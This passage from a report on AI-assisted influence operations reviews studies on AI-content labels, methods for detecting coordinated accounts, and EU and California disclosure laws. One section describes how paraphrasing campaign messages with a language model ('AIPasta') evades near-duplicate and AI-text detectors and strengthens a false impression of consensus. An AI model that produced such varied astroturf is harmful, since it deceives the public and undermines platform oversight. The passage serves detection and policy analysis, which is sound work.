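A label can also miss the deceptive part. A perfect detector would have classified the copied articles on the Burke Institute's website as human-written, but it would not have detected the false bylines.

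Honest political users often have nothing to hide. Nilesh Christopher, a technology reporter, told Daepp and colleagues that people in India had ended up using deepfakes for only two purposes, voter outreach and political memes. A label on a candidate's dubbed speech would be accurate and might be useful, but it wouldn't be evidence of an influence operation.

### Do labels change belief or sharing?

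*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) studied how 4,976 people in the US and UK responded to labels on news headlines. People rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or a model had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a label saying the headline was false.

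Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested arguments instead of headlines in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, and told some that it came from an AI model or from a human expert. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinion by almost ten points on average. The labels did not significantly change that effect, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

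The difference probably comes from what readers were judging. Readers have to trust the source to accept a headline's claim that something happened, but an argument about a policy can seem just as good to them whoever wrote it. If so, AI labels would work better against invented news stories than against comments about electricity bills, which rely on a real grievance.

Labelling only some content may also make the rest look more trustworthy. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) found that when some false headlines carried a fact-checking warning, people rated false headlines without one as more accurate. AI labels might have a similar effect, which would benefit operators who avoid them. A label that names the sponsor is more useful to readers because it identifies who wants to persuade them.

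### Finding coordination without knowing who wrote the text

Social networks can look for accounts that act together without knowing how their text was produced. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco et al., 2021) describes a general method. An analyst chooses a type of trace, such as shared links, images, sequences of hashtags or posting times. Software connects accounts whose traces match, giving more weight to unusual matches. It then discards weak connections, and a person examines the clusters that remain.

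Repeated matches in timing are stronger evidence of coordination than a single match. If two unconnected accounts each share a link at a random moment in the same day, the chance that they do so within a minute of each other is about 0.14%. The chance that this happens with three separate links is about three in a billion. Real people don't post at random, because they react to the same news and read the same newsletters, so the true chance is much higher. An analyst should therefore compare suspicious accounts with others that follow the same topic.

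Account creation dates work in a similar way. Hundreds of accounts that opened within days of each other and later promoted the same obscure websites are much harder to explain as coincidence than a few that opened in the same month. The network can also check for shared devices, phone numbers and payment details.

Near-duplicate text is another useful trace. A simple measure divides the number of words two posts share by the number of different words they contain between them. Exact copies score 1. "Data centres are pushing up our electricity bills" and "Our power costs keep rising because of data centres" share three of 14 words, so they score only 0.21. Software that compares meanings would rate them as very similar, but it would also rate posts by two real neighbours as very similar if both were angry about their bills.

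### When every message has different wording

Language models make it easy to vary wording in this way. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to paraphrase repeated messages from two American disinformation campaigns. They call the result "AIPasta", after "copypasta", internet slang for text that people paste repeatedly. The paraphrases kept the meaning but used much more varied words, and AI-text detectors failed to identify them.

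In an experiment with 1,200 American adults, the paraphrased messages increased the impression that many people agreed with the campaign's false story, while exact copies did not. The two differed little on most other measures. Varied text therefore seems to help astroturfing both by making the fake crowd more convincing and by weakening near-duplicate checks.

Rewording posts has much less effect on the other traces of coordination. Thirty differently worded posts can still link to the same new website, appear within the same few minutes and come from accounts that one person opened. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Luceri and colleagues, 2025) suggests that better organisation may make an automated operation more visible. In its simulations, AI agents that knew who their teammates were, or planned together, formed denser networks and amplified posts more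 closely in step than agents that only shared a goal. Those agents had no reason to hide from investigators, so real operators might be harder to find.

Olejnik also proposes looking at personas. The invented people in his tests kept their tone and politics so stable across different discussions that he thinks excessive consistency could reveal they are fake. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak for now because he scored only replies from models, and many real campaigners say the same thing in the same tone for years.

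Wording alone is now a poor basis for accusing accounts of coordination. Social networks should use similarity of meaning to decide which accounts to compare, then check links, timing and ownership to find out whether one person controls them.

### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required labels and machine-readable marks since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July, kept that date but gave providers more time to mark the output of systems already on the market. According to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*, that grace period ends on 2 December 2026. The amendment also moved the deadline for the high-risk category that includes election-influencing systems to 2 December 2027.

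The Act puts separate duties on providers and on the organisations that use their systems:

| Who | Duty | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a generative system | Mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them | Exempts standard editing help and output that doesn't substantially change the user's material |
| Professional user who publishes a deepfake | Tell people that it is artificial | Lighter disclosure for evident satire, art and fiction |
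| Professional user who publishes AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Tell people that AI generated it | No label needed after human review, if a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility |

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties by following a code of practice, which has around 190 signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The code doesn't require a watermark in text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words). Most social media posts are shorter than that, so the exemption covers much of the material that influence operations produce.

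The editorial exemption creates another gap. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that a publisher can run an article written entirely by AI without a visible label. The French agency's invented journalists couldn't take editorial responsibility for anything, but a reader who saw no label would have no way to know that.

Postwright probably counts as a provider because it sells a generative system under its own name. If it uses a current Claude model, the text already carries a watermark worldwide. If it uses OpenAI's API, it has to switch the watermark on. The food bank can rely on the editorial exemption when a staff member checks a post and the organisation takes responsibility for it. The trial agent publishes without anyone's approval, so the exemption doesn't apply and its posts on public issues need a visible label.

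### What California requires

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It applies to generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users, and covers images, video and audio but, according to National Law Review, not text. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one, and supply a free detection tool. Postwright is far too small to be covered directly, but if a covered provider licenses an image or voice model to Postwright, the contract must require Postwright to keep the disclosures working.

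On 1 January 2027, the law will extend to social networks, file-sharing sites, mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They will have to detect standard provenance data, let users inspect it, and avoid knowingly removing it where technically feasible. This should fix some of the failures that *The Washington Post* found. From the same date, sites that offer models for download must not knowingly provide systems that lack the required disclosures (Mayer Brown, 2025). Copies already downloaded will keep working without those disclosures.
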